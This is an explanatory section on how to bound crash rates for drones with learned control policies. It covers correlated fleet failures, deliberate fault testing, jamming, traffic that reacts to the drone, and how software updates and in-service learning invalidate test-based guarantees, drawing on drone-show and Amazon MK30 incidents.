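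Wind can bring down many more drones at once. At a light show in Melbourne in July 2023, 427 of 500 drones ended up in the harbour. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) found that the wind in the show area was more than twice the drones' limit of 8 m/s. The pilots had measured it only at ground level, where the last readings were just below the limit. The control station displayed the wind speed affecting the drones but had no alarm, and the pilot didn't know about the display. The station lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds.

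A bound for winds up to 8 m/s would not have applied to that flight. But failures can also be correlated within approved conditions, for instance if a policy handles one rare wind direction badly and the whole fleet is in the air when the wind blows from that direction.

To bound the risk of mass failures, the developer has to treat a day of fleet operation as one example. The cost might be 1 if more than five drones crash that day and 0 otherwise. A 1% bound then requires 459 independent days without such a failure. That is more than a year, and neighbouring days are often not independent because they share the same weather. Limiting the number of drones in the air gives quicker protection, as do scout flights, which the Melbourne operator introduced after the accident to measure the wind before a show.

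### Events missing from the rollouts

If a simulator never models motors stopping, the bound does not cover a drone whose motors stop. The developer needs other evidence for this and any other faults or changes that the rollouts leave out.

| Event or change | Evidence that could cover it | When to compute a new bound |
|---|---|---|
| Motor or battery failure | Component failure rates, and rollouts with deliberate faults | After a change of motor, battery or flight computer |
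| Accidental interference | Rollouts with recorded or generated interference | After a change of receiver, or when new transmitters appear on the route |
| Hostile interference | Worst-case analysis and attacks by a security team | After a defence changes the drone's behaviour; new attacks also require new analysis |
| Traffic that reacts | Rollouts in which other aircraft respond to the drone | When traffic grows or other operators change their avoidance rules |
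| Software update | A held-out test of the complete updated drone | Before any update that could change the drone's behaviour |
| Learning after approval | Held-out tests of frozen versions | Before each new version flies |

Causing faults deliberately greatly reduces the testing needed. If a motor stops on one flight in 10,000, a test of 459 ordinary flights has less than a 5% chance of including a failure. Without one, the manufacturer would have to assume that a stopped motor always causes a crash, which adds 0.0001 to the crash rate. If the drone instead survives 459 deliberate motor failures, at random moments in independently drawn environments, the crash rate after a failure is at most 1% at 99% confidence, so motor failures add at most 0.000001 to the overall crash rate.

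Amazon describes tests in which software stops a motor on its MK30 drone or disables the main flight computer. Such tests support a bound only if the manufacturer draws the test conditions at random and counts every outcome. A drone that survives a motor failure in calm, open air might not survive one in a gust between two trees.

### Jamming and deliberate attack

Radio interference is another possible cause of simultaneous failures. City Hub's *Vivid Sydney Drone Shows Halted After Dozens Crash Into Harbour* reports that the organisers of the Sydney show blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment", which the operator said made some drones' positions inaccurate and triggered their automatic safety response. DroneXL (2026) comments that the failsafe worked as designed, but that many drones triggered it within seconds of each other, above open water. The ATSB was still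 collecting evidence and had not confirmed the operator's explanation.

If that explanation is right, every drone's failsafe could have passed when tested alone. Rollouts would have to expose the whole fleet to the same interference to reveal the problem.

Hostile interference is harder to include because an attacker chooses the time and place. Suppose jamming makes the drone crash only at sites beside tall buildings, which are 2% of the sites it visits. Jamming at random sites would cause a crash 2% of the time, but an attacker who knows about the weakness would jam the drone only beside tall buildings. A generalisation bound can cover a fixed method of attack, including how it chooses sites, but not an attacker who adapts to the drone. Worst-case guarantees can cover every attack up to a stated strength, and security teams can look for attacks outside that limit. EASA's guidance also treats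 information security separately from learning assurance.

### Traffic that reacts to the drone

In February 2025, Amazon tested how an MK30 delivery drone responds to trouble after a delivery. Staff had placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, and hit the cart. After landing, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate, and crashed. The NTSB's final report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), gives the probable cause as failure to stay clear of an obstacle. Separate tests with carts and with intruding drones could have missed this combination.

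The other drone in that test flew where its pilot had planned. In ordinary traffic, other aircraft also change course in response to the drone. If a developer replays recorded flight paths in the simulator, the recorded aircraft can't react this way. In reality, the drone and another aircraft might both dodge to the same side. A bound based on the replayed recordings would not cover encounters in which other aircraft react to the drone.

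A developer can account for other aircraft responding to the drone by including the rule each aircraft follows in the environment, instead of its path. Each rollout then includes those responses, and the usual bound applies as long as the rules and the amount of traffic stay the same. An increase in traffic alone can require a new bound, because 100 drones form 4,950 pairs that might meet, and 200 drones form 19,900.

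### Updates and learning after approval

In December 2024, two MK30s on a test range cut power to their propellers in mid-air, four minutes apart, one at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet. DroneDJ (2025) reports that, according to the NTSB, the drones wrongly determined they had landed because of an altitude error "from a new software installation". Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) adds that the update had made the height sensors more easily confused by rain. According to FLYING, however, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both accounts connect the crashes to the software. The MK30 also lacked a backup landing sensor that the previous model had.

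On a drone with a learned policy, such an update could invalidate the bound even if it left every weight of the policy unchanged, because the bound depends on everything that affects the flight. Removing a sensor could do the same. The manufacturer can skip a new test only if it can prove that an update doesn't affect the drone's behaviour, for instance because it only changes the format of a maintenance log.

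Frequent updates, like testing many policies, also lower the confidence that all the bounds hold at once. If a manufacturer issues twelve updates a year, each update needs 706 failure-free environments for all twelve 1% bounds to hold simultaneously with 99% confidence.

Settings can be wrong even without an update. At a drone show in Orlando, the flight area was 59 feet out of position, and the pilot had not updated the geofence (the virtual boundary around the flight area). A bound computed from rollouts that always start with correct settings doesn't cover such mistakes. The operator now requires locked flight settings and an independent check of each show's parameters.

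A policy that keeps learning in service changes too often to be retested after each change. One compromise is to prepare 100 versions in advance, test each in the same 917 environments, and let the drone switch only among versions that had no failures in those tests. Each of these versions would have a 1% bound on its failure rate, and all the bounds would hold simultaneously with 99% confidence.

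Even this covers switching between versions only if the choice doesn't depend on the site ahead. Suppose two versions each crash at 1% of sites, but at different ones. A rule that chooses a version for each site could avoid every crash, or it could always pick the version that crashes there and so crash at 2% of sites. With 100 such versions, the separate bounds allow a crash rate of up to 100%. The developer therefore has to freeze the switching rule too, and test it together with the versions.
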